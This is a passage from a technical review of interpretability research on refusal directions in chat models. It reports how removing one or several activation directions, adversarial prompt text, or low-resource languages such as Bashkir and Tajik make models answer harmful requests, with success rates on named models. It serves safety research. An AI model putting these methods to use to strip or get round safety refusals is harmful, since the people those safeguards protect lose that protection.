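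Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, later commented that he hadn't thought the paper especially important because he already considered it standard wisdom that most concepts correspond to single directions. If this expectation is right, researchers should find a refusal direction more or less regardless of what safety fine-tuning did, and its existence needs no special explanation such as efficient laziness. However, Nanda was reporting what he expected rather than a measurement.

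A general tendency to encode concepts as directions would explain why refusal takes up one direction once the model has a concept of it, but not why requests for a forged prescription and for a computer virus both activate that direction. Efficient laziness and a concept of harm inherited from pretraining could both explain why they do.

### Replications

Later studies have repeated the experiment with random directions as a control. Leung (2026), in *Does a single direction mediate refusal?*, ran a small version on Qwen2.5-1.5B and set the criteria for success beforehand. Removing the fitted direction reduced refusals of harmful test prompts from 100 per cent to zero, while removing a random one left them at 100 per cent. Adding the fitted direction raised refusals of harmless prompts from 16 to 84 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for a random vector of the same length. A second run on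 newly sampled prompts gave similar results. Leung also tried Gemma 3 1B but could not test it properly, because the model refused only about 40 per cent of harmful prompts to begin with.

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) studied a related direction for declining to answer, whether because a question is unclear, beyond the model's knowledge or unsafe. It found no clear systematic effect from steering with random vectors, though this control used a single run.

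These controls are more informative about adding a direction than about removing one. In a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, a random direction accounts for on average 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, so removing it changes very little. A harder test would remove a direction along which activations vary about as much as along the refusal direction, such as the difference between activations on two kinds of harmless prompt.

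*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) tested whether removing the direction also affects abilities related to refusal, using questions about hazardous subjects in biology, chemistry and computer security. Removal lowered the model's tendency to refuse when it had to answer in its own words, but hardly changed its probability of choosing the correct letter on multiple-choice versions. The direction therefore does not seem to carry the knowledge needed to answer.

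Results for newer models are less consistent. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, removed a difference-in-means direction from several Qwen models and counted how often they then gave harmful answers. The rate rose from 1 to 65 per cent in Qwen2.5 7B and from 2 to 51 per cent in Qwen3 4B, but from zero to only 7 per cent in Qwen3 8B and 6 per cent in Qwen3 14B. Removing up to ten random directions had no effect on the two larger models, but it did make the smallest, Qwen3 1.7B, noticeably more compliant, possibly because a model that small is easy to disturb.

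Winninger concluded that one direction is not enough for the larger models. However, *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reported a 91 per cent success rate for removing a single direction from Qwen3 14B. That direction was chosen for its effect after a search over layers and token positions. The two experiments used different test prompts, but a gap of 85 points suggests that the choice of direction matters a lot. Failing to find a controlling direction is therefore weak evidence that none exists. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models have whole cones of refusal directions, but it also found that adding a difference-in-means direction induced refusal in every model it tested.

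The Qwen3 models are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) removed the refusal direction from four such models. Compliance rose in all of them, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and scores on harmless reasoning tests typically fell by a relative 5 to 30 per cent. This damage makes it harder to argue that the direction is specific to refusal.

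Part of the reason may be that the model's written reasoning also affects whether it refuses. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, steered one reasoning model away from refusal on 100 harmful requests, all of which it normally refused. The model complied with 39 per cent when they kept its original reasoning text, 70 per cent when they removed the text and 94 per cent when they let it write new reasoning under steering. When they supplied the new reasoning without steering, it complied with 48 per cent. The text evidently has its own effect on the decision, although it may work by activating the same direction again when the model reads it.

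Yang and colleagues also used human labels to check the usual way of counting refusals, which is to search for a list of stock phrases. The list caught only 36 per cent of their model's refusals, while a classifier model caught 84 per cent. Leung's replication used such a list, so its large effects are more trustworthy than its exact percentages.

### Transfer across languages

Tests in other languages help show whether a refusal direction does more than make an English opening such as "I cannot" more likely. If that were all it did, removing it should have little effect on refusals in Thai, which begin with different words. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless prompts into 13 languages besides English. Removing the direction fitted to English greatly increased compliance in the other languages.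 They also fitted directions to German, Chinese and Thai in three models, and removing any one of these brought compliance close to or above 90 per cent across the languages. The directions were nearly parallel.

This makes it unlikely that the direction is tied to particular words, and it suggests that the models do not have a separate refusal mechanism for each language. It does not show that safety fine-tuning created the shared mechanism, because models trained on multilingual text often represent the same meaning in similar ways even without it.

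Yoruba was the main exception. Llama-3.1 8B complied with 82.9 per cent of harmful prompts in Yoruba before any intervention, compared with 1.9 per cent in English. In Gemma 2 9B, adding the English direction cut compliance from 58 to 28 per cent in Yoruba and to zero in most other languages.

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, extended the test to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on Qwen2.5 14B. The unmodified model complied with 25 per cent of harmful prompts in Belarusian, 88 per cent in Bashkir and 92 per cent in Tajik. Removing the English direction raised compliance in Belarusian to over 99 per cent, and removing the Belarusian direction worked nearly as well on English. Removing the Bashkir direction had almost no effect on compliance in English and lowered it in Bashkir from 88 to 72 per cent.

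Ivanova concludes that directions from languages with very weak safety behaviour do not reliably control refusal in any language. That is a little too strong for Tajik, since removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 25 to 72 per cent. But the general pattern makes sense, because it is hard to fit a refusal direction in a language where the model rarely refuses. Adding the English direction cut compliance to 41 per cent in Bashkir and 43 per cent in Tajik, so the later part of the English mechanism still partly works in both.

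The weak point may therefore be the link between the request and the shared direction. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested three models in 18 languages and found that probes reliably detected harmful requests in languages such as Turkish, Hindi and Swahili, even where the models often complied. The activations did not extend far enough along the English refusal direction to trigger a refusal. In the languages with the least training data, such as Yoruba and Zulu, probe accuracy fell close to chance in the later layers, so the models may not have represented the harm at all.

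## Is there one refusal direction or several?

The difference in means gives one vector for each layer and token, so an experiment built on it cannot find a second refusal direction in the same place. Researchers using other methods have found many directions that control refusal in a single model. This is only weak evidence against a shared pathway, because even a network whose refusals depend on a single number can have many such directions.

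### Finding directions by optimisation

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They started with a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent, the method normally used to train a network's weights, while keeping the model's weights fixed. They optimised the vector so that removing it would make the model answer harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones, and adding it would make the model refuse harmless requests.

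They tried this on seven chat models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The optimised directions controlled refusal about as well as the difference in means. In Llama 3 8B, removing the optimised direction gave a harmful-compliance score of 80.3 out of 100, and removing the difference in means gave 79.7. But removing the optimised directions had milder side effects. On TruthfulQA, where Arditi and colleagues had seen consistent losses, the drop in score was 40 per cent smaller on average. Qwen2.5 14B fell from 70.8 to 67.9, compared with 63.3 when the difference in means was removed. Some of the original damage therefore probably came from other information mixed into the difference in means, not from the loss of refusal.

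A direction can evidently be sufficient for refusal without being necessary for it. In Llama 3 8B, removing a direction optimised only to cause refusals when added gave a compliance score of about 20. Removing directions that were also optimised to stop refusals when removed gave scores above 80.

### The refusal cone

The researchers then looked for whole regions of directions. Take N directions b₁, …, b_N at right angles to one another, and form every combination

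r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N,

where no λ is negative and at least one is positive. These combinations make up an N-dimensional cone, and it is a refusal cone if every direction in it controls refusal. With N = 2 it is a quarter of a plane. The definition leaves out negative values because the reverse of a refusal direction would work against refusal.

Wollschläger and colleagues found refusal cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. They tested each cone by drawing 256 random directions from it and removing each in turn. As the cones gained dimensions, removing the least effective directions became worse at stopping refusals. In the Qwen2.5 family, this happened at lower dimensions in smaller models, so larger models seem to support larger cones. The researchers suggest this is because larger models have a wider residual stream, with 5,120 dimensions in the 14-billion-parameter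 model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter one. Causing refusals was easier than stopping them, and nearly all directions in the larger cones could still cause them.

A single mechanism can produce a refusal cone. For example, a network's activation might consist of two numbers, with the network refusing whenever their sum exceeds 4. Harmless prompts sit at (0, 0) and harmful ones at (3, 3). Removing the direction (1, 0) takes a harmful prompt to (0, 3), where the sum is only 3, so the refusal stops. Removing (0, 1) or any direction between the two also stops it. The difference in means is (3, 3), which has length about 4.24. Adding a vector of that length in any of these directions to a harmless prompt raises the sum to at least 4.24 and causes a refusal. These directions therefore form a two-dimensional refusal cone, even though the network decides whether to refuse from a single sum.

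The same network helps explain why the worst directions weaken. If the sum has N equal parts instead of two, removing one part takes away 1/N of it, or 50 per cent for two parts and 20 per cent for five. Adding a vector along one part's axis, as long as the difference in means, supplies 1/√N of the harmful sum, which is still 45 per cent for five parts. Removal should therefore fail before addition as the cone grows, as it does in the Qwen2.5 models.

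There is some evidence that directions within a cone have different effects. In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers drew several directions from a four-dimensional cone and, for each prompt, counted only the most effective one. With few draws, this overcame more refusals than sampling the same number of random replies under a single direction. With many draws, the randomness of the replies mattered more. But the network with one sum could produce this result too. In that network, a prompt at (5, 1) stops triggering a refusal if we remove (1, 0) but not (0, 1), and the reverse is true of a prompt at (1, 5).

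### When are two directions independent?

Directions at right angles can still affect each other, because later layers compute new values from what earlier layers wrote. Suppose a harmful prompt has the activation (2, 3) at one layer, and the next layer adds the second number to the first, giving (5, 3). If we remove the second direction before that addition, the activation becomes (2, 0) and the first number stays at 2. If the network refuses only when the first number ends above 4, removing either direction will stop the refusal, even though both belong to a single chain of steps.

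Wollschläger and colleagues saw this kind of interaction in real models. They optimised a refusal direction to be at right angles to the difference-in-means direction. Removing the optimised direction weakened the difference-in-means direction in the activations of later layers, and removing the difference-in-means direction weakened the optimised one.

They therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions a and b pass it if, at every layer l that the researchers examine,

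cos(x_l, a) = cos(x_l⁻ᵇ, a) and cos(x_l, b) = cos(x_l⁻ᵃ, b).

Here x_l is the normal activation at layer l, and x_l⁻ᵇ is the activation at that layer in a run without b. The cosine measures how closely an activation aligns with a direction. The researchers' search included a penalty for violating these equations. They applied it only to the first 90 per cent of layers because applying it close to the output restricted the model's replies too much.

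The search found a direction that controlled refusal and was nearly independent of the difference in means. The researchers then looked for further directions, each independent of the earlier ones, and found several that worked better than random vectors. Each new direction tended to be less effective than the last. This may mean that a model has only a few independent refusal directions, or that the search gets harder as constraints accumulate. Results varied considerably between runs, so the researchers trained five candidates for each direction and kept the best.

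In Gemma 2 2B, compliance rose with each extra direction removed. Once four were removed, it exceeded the result for the difference in means, though later gains were smaller. Removing several difference-in-means vectors from different layers brought no such improvement, possibly because those vectors largely repeat the same information. *Refusal is redundantly distributed not localized*, a forum post about Llama 3.1 8B, reports a similar redundancy. Removing each layer's own vector worked equally well with or without layer 12, which had supplied the original direction.

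If the independent directions are real, refusal does not depend on the difference-in-means direction alone. A model can express that direction at full strength and still stop refusing when another direction is removed. But the effects of these directions might still combine at a later step. In a network that adds two numbers, removing either number leaves the other unchanged, and removing both lowers the sum more than removing one, even though both feed into the same sum. Independence and additivity are therefore good evidence that the directions contribute separately to refusal, but weaker evidence that their effects stay separate all the way to the reply.

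### Does the model use the directions it responds to?

An optimiser selects vectors for their effect, whether or not the model normally uses them, so it may find directions that work only because the edit pushes the model into an unusual state. *Whose Effect Is It?* discusses a small linear network that shows this problem. The network writes its input along (1, 0, 1) and reads its output along (0, 2, 1). An input of 1 gives the activation (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1. The activation's second number is always zero in normal use, but changing it would strongly affect the output.

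Removing the direction (1, 1, 1)/√3 changes the activation to (1/3, −2/3, 1/3) and the output to 2 × (−2/3) + 1/3 = −1. Deleting the entire activation would only have brought the output to 0. Removing one direction has a larger effect because it gives the unused second number a value of −2/3. Optimising for a large effect would favour such a direction.

The difference in means is less prone to this problem because it comes from activations on real prompts and is not adjusted to increase its effect. The residual stream also seems less prone to it, but *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that even the residual-stream direction validated in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* had a larger effect than replacing the whole activation.

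Wollschläger and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that their directions do more than activate unused parts of the network. One is that the directions' effects add up, which they take to show that the directions capture different aspects of refusal. This does not fully answer the objection, because the effects of several edits that each activate an unused part could also add up.

The other is that changes to a prompt can affect the directions. The researchers used an automated search to find text that weakened the first independent direction when added to harmful prompts. The model complied with 36 per cent of the altered prompts, close to the rate when the researchers removed the direction itself. The direction therefore does not lie wholly in a part of the activation space that no input affects. But the search also rewarded compliance directly, so weakening the direction may not have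 caused all of it, and text found this way is unlike an ordinary request.

A more natural test would compare the model's activations along the direction for ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. Researchers could then set the activation for a harmful prompt to the value measured on harmless ones, as Che and Li propose, instead of to zero. If the model still stopped refusing, it would be hard to dismiss the direction as an artefact.

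The researchers also acknowledge that they trained all their directions on the same target replies, which they produced by removing or adding the difference-in-means direction. The search therefore favoured vectors that imitate that direction's effects, and it may have missed mechanisms that lead to other forms of refusal. This means the count of directions could be too low as well as too high.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in tests on two models and five traits, vectors that pointed in different directions had indistinguishable effects on behaviour. It concludes that steering works, but that we cannot tell what a vector represents from its effects alone. This applies to the original refusal direction as much as to the directions in a cone.

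### Other methods for finding several directions

Two methods can return different vectors even when the groups they compare differ in only one way. Suppose harmful and harmless activations differ on average by (3, 1), and the variance within each group is 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The difference-in-means method returns (3, 1). A standard linear classifier divides each component by its variance, because a difference along a noisy axis is less informative, and returns (3/9, 1/1) = (1/3, 1). The cosine similarity between the two vectors is 0.6.

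*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found this effect when comparing activations for refusals and wrong answers. The difference in means had 96 per cent of its length in the plane where activations varied most, compared with 47 per cent for the classifier's direction. A low cosine similarity between two methods' refusal directions is therefore weak evidence that refusal has several dimensions.

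*Refusal Beyond a Single Direction* (Rocchetti and Ferrara, 2026) compared the difference in means with iterative nullspace projection on five chat models. Iterative nullspace projection trains a classifier to separate harmful from harmless activations, removes the direction the classifier used, and repeats this on what remains. Removing all the directions found this way suppressed refusal less than removing the difference in means alone. Many directions can separate two groups of prompts without influencing refusal much.

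Rocchetti and Ferrara found that reversing the directions worked about as well as removing the difference in means. Reversal moved harmful prompts into the harmless cluster, whereas deletion had left them between the two clusters. They suggest that models may represent the absence of a concept differently from its opposite. A simpler possibility is that deletion does not move the activation far enough towards a value typical of harmless prompts. Most of the suppression remained when they used only the leading directions, so fewer directions matter than the many a classifier can find.

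*SOM Directions Are Better than One* (Piras, Mura and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence for several directions. The team used a self-organising map, which spreads a grid of linked points over a set of data so that neighbouring points cover similar examples. They fitted 16 points to activations on harmful prompts, then subtracted the average activation on harmless prompts from each to get 16 candidate directions. They then searched for the most effective combination of two to seven directions.

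Removing a combination of directions worked better than removing the single difference in means in all eight models tested. Compliance rose from 15 per cent with the single direction removed to 88 per cent with a combination removed in Llama 3 8B, and from 39 to 96 per cent in Gemma 2 9B. In Llama 2 7B with its default system prompt, the setting in which Arditi and colleagues had found a large exception, it rose from zero to 59 per cent. However, the researchers tried up to 512 combinations on separate validation prompts for each number of directions from two to seven, while the single direction was just the difference in means at a chosen layer. Part of the gain may come from this extra search.

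The directions overlapped considerably, and Piras and colleagues argue that methods that force directions to be at right angles may miss closely related ones that matter. But their method makes overlap hard to avoid, because every direction starts from the same harmless average. In Llama 2 7B, the harmful and harmless averages were 8.82 apart, and activations lay a mean distance of 5.85 from their group's average. If two harmful activations were each offset by that distance from the harmful average, in unrelated directions at right angles to the difference in means, the resulting directions would still have a cosine of 8.82²/(8.82² + 5.85²) ≈ 0.69. Removing seven directions reduced the spread of the harmful activations to 1.25, so it removed much of what distinguished harmful prompts from one another, along with whatever caused refusal.

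### Do larger models need more directions?

Winninger had found that removing the difference in means did little in the larger Qwen3 models, and also tested a method that returns several directions. The method fits a nonlinear classifier to activations from harmful and harmless requests, then ranks directions by how quickly the classifier's output changes along them. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered after Winninger removed the top one, three or five directions.

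| Model | One direction | Three directions | Five directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77 | 75 | 96 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 73 | 72 | 94 |
| Qwen3 4B | 52 | 83 | 92 |
| Qwen3 8B | 20 | 62 | 73 |
| Qwen3 14B | 6 | 17 | 19 |

Winninger takes this as a sign that larger models represent refusal in more dimensions. But the method may instead find worse directions in larger models. If five directions at right angles to each other each capture a fifth of the squared length of one true refusal direction, removing any one of them has a limited effect, while removing all five removes the true direction completely. The result for Qwen3 14B fits the second explanation better, because even five directions gave only 19 per cent, whereas *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* reported 91 per cent with one carefully chosen direction.

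Adding the lower-ranked directions also failed to cause refusals reliably. In Qwen3 8B, adding the top direction made the model refuse harmless requests. Adding the second did so for some requests but soon made the output incoherent. The third and fourth had almost no effect, and the fifth had none. These directions do not form a refusal cone, in which every direction must both stop and cause refusals.

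The data add further uncertainty. Winninger used 720 pairs of prompts, 500 of them for training, from collections with many requests about cybersecurity and few about self-harm. Filtering reduced the imbalance, but Winninger describes the dataset as temporary and warns that classifiers can be very sensitive to its main topic. The two models that graded the answers agreed 84 per cent of the time.

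The effect of model size in these experiments differs from the one Wollschläger and colleagues reported. Their larger models had more directions that were each enough to stop refusals. In Winninger's, no single direction was enough, and the model kept refusing until several were removed. These arrangements are almost opposite, although both could be described as refusal having more dimensions in larger models.

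### Could refusal be nonlinear?

Piras and colleagues propose that refusal might occupy a curved surface, or manifold, rather than a straight line. They cite evidence that language models represent the days of the week in a circle. They could not observe a refusal manifold directly, so they used activations on harmful prompts as a stand-in. Those activations also vary with topic, length and wording, so any curvature in them could reflect differences between the prompts more than the model's decision to refuse.

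Winninger reports that linear classifiers were over 95 per cent accurate on a narrow, mostly English set of prompts, but did much worse on a more varied set in four languages. Llama Guard 3, a language model trained to detect unsafe content, classified about 82 per cent of the multilingual pairs correctly. Winninger takes the gap between its accuracy and that of the linear classifiers as evidence of nonlinear structure. But Llama Guard reads the text with its own network, while the linear classifiers see only activations from one layer of Qwen3 8B. A nonlinear classifier trained on the same activations would be a better comparison, though even a large improvement would only show that nonlinear structure helps detect harmful prompts, not that refusal depends on it.

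### What several directions mean for efficient laziness

The independent directions do not fit well with the strict version of the explanation, in which training sends every refusal through the single direction found by the difference in means. If the model really uses these independent directions, the strict version is false. A looser version, in which several signals contribute to one shared decision, could still be true. The explanation is about how many routes training builds, whereas a cone counts the directions that work at a given layer. These numbers can differ, as in the network that adds two numbers, which has many working directions but only one decision.

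When refusals differ in part, the most efficient network in the earlier example had one large component and many small ones, so efficiency doesn't predict a single direction. Winninger's ranking looks somewhat like this, since removing the lower-ranked directions but keeping the top one was much less effective. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) linked the low dimension of refusal in a small OLMo 2 model to the repetitive openings of its training refusals, and found that more varied openings can spread refusal over more directions. The number of directions may therefore depend on how uniform the training replies are, even if the topics share a pathway.

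A small number of dimensions is not strong support for efficient laziness either. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) found that alignment is only modestly more concentrated than generic concepts, so much of the concentration may be unrelated to safety training. The effect of model size adds little support, because the saving from a shared route in the cost example depends on the number of topics, not the network's width.

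Independent directions would be a serious problem for the "efficient laziness" explanation if each handled different requests, such as one for fraud and another for weapons. The results for independent directions can't show whether this happens, because they are averaged over mixed harmful requests. Joad and colleagues did separate refusals by category and found different directions, which raises the question of how much those categories have in common.

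## Do different reasons for refusing share a common core?

Chat models refuse requests for several reasons. A request may be harmful, require an ability the model lacks, such as listening to a recording, or leave out information needed for an answer. Joad and colleagues compared 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. They concluded that all 11 share a core of internal features and differ in a tail of more specific ones. Their experiments show some sharing, but several of the main numbers make it look greater than it is.

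### Eleven refusal directions

The prompts came from four public datasets. Six of the kinds concern safety or policy, including crime, hate speech and unqualified professional advice. Two concern the model's limits, one covering requests for things it can't do and the other "humanizing" questions that treat it as a person. Two more cover questions that are incomplete or have no definite answer. The last comes from XSTest, a dataset for measuring over-refusal, and the paper gives it that label. However, an appendix describes its refused prompts as XSTest's unsafe ones, which makes it a seventh safety category.

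For each kind, the researchers computed a direction as the difference in means between 32 prompts that the model should decline and 32 harmless ones. In Gemma, directions fitted to different samples of the same kind were almost parallel, with average cosines of 0.97 to 0.99. Directions for different kinds were much less alike, with an average cosine of 0.55 over all 55 pairs. Joad and colleagues give 0.4 to 0.6 as the typical range. Crime and hate speech were the closest pair, at 0.92, while incomplete questions and XSTest were slightly opposed, at −0.06.

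The directions form two clusters. The average cosine similarity is 0.71 among the seven safety directions, 0.64 among the other four, and 0.42 between the clusters. Some of this similarity comes from the method, because ten of the 11 directions use the same pool of harmless prompts, and anything unusual about that pool appears in all ten.

The clusters do not seem simply to reflect the subjects of the prompts. When the researchers labelled the prompts by subject, each of the 11 kinds of refusal covered many subjects, and politics and law appeared in all of them.

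*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* controlled for subject more tightly. It used 213 sets of four similar prompts. Each set had one unanswerable prompt, which referred to something fictional or unverifiable, one unsafe prompt, and answerable versions of both. Across six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. The standard Gemma 2 9B had a similarity of 0.71, well above the 0.42 that Joad and colleagues found between their clusters.

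Part of the separation in the earlier figures may therefore come from unmatched prompts. But the matching could also have created similarity, because the topics included malware, weapons and stalking, and the model might still classify a question about a fictional target as harmful.

The same study reports that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 on the line midway between them. This adds no evidence beyond the cosine between the two directions, because a cosine of c always gives a projection of √((1 + c)/2). Even directions at right angles would give 0.71.

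### Does every direction have the same effect?

Joad and colleagues tested steering on 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. The unmodified model refused exactly half of each group. Adding any of the 11 directions to Gemma made it refuse at least 92 per cent of the harmful prompts and 93 per cent of the harmless ones. Llama and Qwen behaved similarly, except with the direction for incomplete questions. With that direction, Llama refused 65 per cent of the harmful prompts and 70 per cent of the harmless ones, while Qwen's refusals barely changed.

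The researchers describe the directions as a single control knob. But at these strengths the model refuses nearly everything, so a weak direction and a powerful one would look alike. Their appendix reports results for Gemma at lower strengths, where the directions differ. The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts that Gemma refused.

| Steering strength | Seven safety directions | Four other directions |
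|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21–29 | 20–24 |
| 30 | 56–82 | 38–40 |
| 60 | 96–100 | 47–71 |
| 100 | 98–100 | 88–97 |

The directions may still act on a shared refusal mechanism, with some having a stronger effect than others. At strength 30, the crime direction made Gemma refuse 98 per cent of harmful prompts and 66 per cent of harmless ones. The humanizing direction needed strength 60 to produce similar refusal rates, 100 and 66 per cent.

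This would make sense if each direction causes refusal only through a common component, because a direction with a cosine of 0.5 to that component supplies half as much of it at the same strength. The four non-safety directions have cosines of 0.40 to 0.57 with the crime direction, which roughly fits this explanation. However, their cosines with the direction from WildGuardMix, a general safety dataset, are only 0.13 to 0.31.

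There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. Gemma refused at least 89 per cent of the harmful prompts at every strength, so only the results for harmless prompts could vary much. The baseline also looks wrong, because Gemma should refuse half of the harmless prompts in this test without steering, yet it refused under 30 per cent at strength 10. Steering towards refusal is unlikely to have reduced over-refusal in all 11 cases, so these runs may have used different prompts or scoring from the baseline. Comparisons between directions are probably more reliable than the absolute rates.

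The results for Llama were slightly different. At a moderate strength, every direction produced over-refusal of 30 to 34 per cent, but refusals of harmful prompts rose to 56 to 60 per cent with the safety directions and 46 to 55 per cent with the others. The safety directions may therefore separate harmful prompts from harmless ones slightly better, although the differences are small for 100 prompts of each type.

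### Style of refusal

The directions differ more clearly in how they make the model refuse. When Joad and colleagues asked the model for help stealing from an old lady, the humanizing direction made it reply that it was an AI and could not steal. The direction for incomplete questions made it say that it did not understand, and the safety directions made it cite law and morality.

Each direction was tested on 25 harmful prompts, and a language model sorted the resulting refusals by the reason given. In Gemma, the humanizing and unsupported-request directions produced refusals about the model's limits every time, and the direction for incomplete questions produced complaints about unclear requests 76 per cent of the time. The type of refusal depended less on the direction in Llama, where the most common response to the humanizing direction was an ordinary safety refusal, at 48 per cent. In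 Qwen, steering with the direction for incomplete questions mostly produced replies that were not refusals.

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, changed the wording of Gemma 2 9B's refusals while leaving its decision to refuse mostly unchanged. They used questions about the model itself, such as requests to reveal its system prompt, which it normally declines by talking about being a language model. When they added a harmful-request direction at twice its natural size, words and phrases typical of safety refusals rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, compared with at most 2.2 for random directions of the same size. The model still refused more than 80 per cent of the time.

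The word list included stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", so part of the change was that refusals became more formulaic. The test also used only ten prompts. The wording changed much less when the direction for questions about the model was added to harmful requests.

Joad and colleagues also had a language model rewrite each prompt to invite a different kind of refusal on the same subject, and built new directions from the results. Rewriting safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities worked best. Steering with the new direction raised refusals based on the model's limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewritings shifted only four to seven refusals towards the intended style, and two had no effect. The researchers conclude that the directions mainly track the reason for refusing and not the topic, but the support for this is modest because only one of the six rewritings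 clearly succeeded.

### What happens when a direction is removed?

Removing a direction is a better test of a shared core than steering with it, because removal shows which refusals depend on that direction. Joad and colleagues report two removal results for Gemma that seem to conflict. In one test, removing a single safety direction cut the refusal rate from 100 per cent to 0–15 per cent for all seven safety categories, but only to 34–45 per cent for the other four categories. In the other test, removing the WildGuardMix safety direction stopped only 1.8 per cent of refusals.

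These can't be the same direction. The appendix describes another direction, built from 32 harmful and 32 harmless curated WildGuardMix prompts, which stopped 95.7 per cent of Gemma's safety refusals. The first test probably used this direction or a similar one.

The paper's main result on sharing needs a similar correction. In its summary table, a direction built from all 11 kinds is credited with stopping 87.1 per cent of refusals in Qwen, 69.5 per cent in Llama and 81.1 per cent in Gemma. According to the appendix, the Qwen figure comes from the curated WildGuardMix direction, and the other two are the best of five attempts with a filtered selection of prompts. Directions that simply combined equal numbers of prompts from all 11 kinds did much worse.

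| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of refusal, range over 11 | 0.9–73.5 | 14.1–39.1 | 0.0–14.1 |
| Three prompts from each kind, average of five attempts | 35.0 | 37.9 | 45.8 |
| Filtered selection from all kinds, average of five attempts | 51.4 | 65.5 | 78.9 |
| Curated WildGuardMix set | 87.1 | 60.5 | 75.8 |

The figures are percentages of refusals stopped. Llama's may be too high because, according to the appendix, its test prompts were ones a Qwen model had refused. Llama might have answered some of them anyway, which would explain why no direction scored below 14 per cent.

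Most of the directions in the top row failed on the kind of refusal they came from, as well as on other kinds. Gemma's hate speech direction, for example, stopped 0.6 per cent of refusals in a pool of safety prompts that included hate speech. We therefore can't use these directions' failures on other kinds to judge whether each kind of refusal has its own mechanism.

It is also unclear why the two WildGuardMix directions differ so much. Random sampling is an unlikely reason, since directions from separate samples of that dataset have an average cosine similarity of 0.98. How the researchers selected the curated prompts seems to matter. As with the Qwen3 models, one failed direction is poor evidence that no direction would work.

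The curated direction came entirely from safety prompts, yet removing it from Qwen stopped 75.7 per cent of refusals that had nothing to do with safety, along with 92.4 per cent of safety refusals. This is the best evidence in the paper for a common core. Removing most of the other directions did not work, which serves as a rough control because it shows that removing just any direction is not enough. In Gemma, however, removing the curated direction stopped only 25 per cent of non-safety refusals, so the shared part is apparently much larger in some models than in others.

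Results from *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* also suggest that the sharing is lopsided. Classifiers trained to separate unsafe prompts from safe ones also separated unanswerable questions from answerable ones with 80 to 86 per cent accuracy. Classifiers trained on unanswerable questions were only 58 to 63 per cent accurate at separating unsafe prompts from safe ones, where chance is 50. The researchers propose that a shared component first triggers refusal and the model's last layers then specify the reason. The accuracy gap fits this account, but probing results can't confirm it.

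### A core and a tail of SAE latents

Joad and colleagues next used SAEs to look for the features that make up the directions in Gemma and Llama, examining the token just before the reply. For each kind of refusal, they scored each SAE latent by the fraction of refused harmful prompts on which it was active, minus the fraction of answered harmless prompts on which it was active. A latent active on 28 of 32 refused prompts and 4 of 32 answered ones would score 0.875 − 0.125 = 0.75.

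Steering with the average direction of the ten highest-scoring latents increased refusals of every kind in both models, while steering with random latents had much weaker effects. The high-scoring latents are therefore related to refusal.

To measure overlap, the researchers listed the 1,000 highest-scoring latents for each of 11 kinds of refusal, out of 16,384 latents in the Gemma SAE. Depending on the layer, 878 to 893 latents appeared in all 11 lists. Joad and colleagues call these the core. About 300 more, which they call the tail, appeared in some lists but not all.

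A core of nearly 900 latents is hard to believe. Khindkar and Povarova used a layer 20 SAE of the same size from the same public collection, and only about 91 of its latents are active at a typical token. A list of 1,000 must therefore include many latents that are rarely active on these prompts, and perhaps some that never are. Latents that are never active all score zero, so if the ranking breaks ties in a fixed order, the same ones will fill the bottom of all 11 lists. The overlap would then be large even if the kinds of refusal shared few active latents. Overlap between much shorter lists would be a better measure.

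The researchers also rebuilt each refusal direction from its high-scoring latents. The rebuilt versions had average cosines of 0.85 to 0.97 with the originals, so the latents capture most of each direction. The researchers take this as a sign that the directions use largely the same features. But they chose the latents separately for each kind of refusal, so the rebuilt versions could match the originals just as well even if the 11 directions had no latents in common.

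The descriptions of individual latents suggest a mixture of general and specific features. Some latents ranked in the top ten across datasets, including ones that GPT-4 labelled as harmful or prohibited content. Others appeared only in narrow categories, such as dated stock tips or requests to transcribe audio. However, the labels depended on which prompts GPT-4 was given. It labelled one latent as public-harm communications when given the combined data, and as requests for unsupported formats when given only prompts about the model's abilities. The latent could have both roles, or its label could just reflect the examples provided.

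Khindkar and Povarova tested directly whether different refusals depend on different latents. When they removed 250 latents at layer 20 of Gemma that were more active on harmful requests than on neutral ones, refusals of harmful requests fell from 100 to 55 per cent, but the model still declined every question about itself. When they instead removed 250 latents chosen using those questions, refusals of questions about the model fell to 35 per cent, while refusals of harmful requests fell only to 95 per cent.

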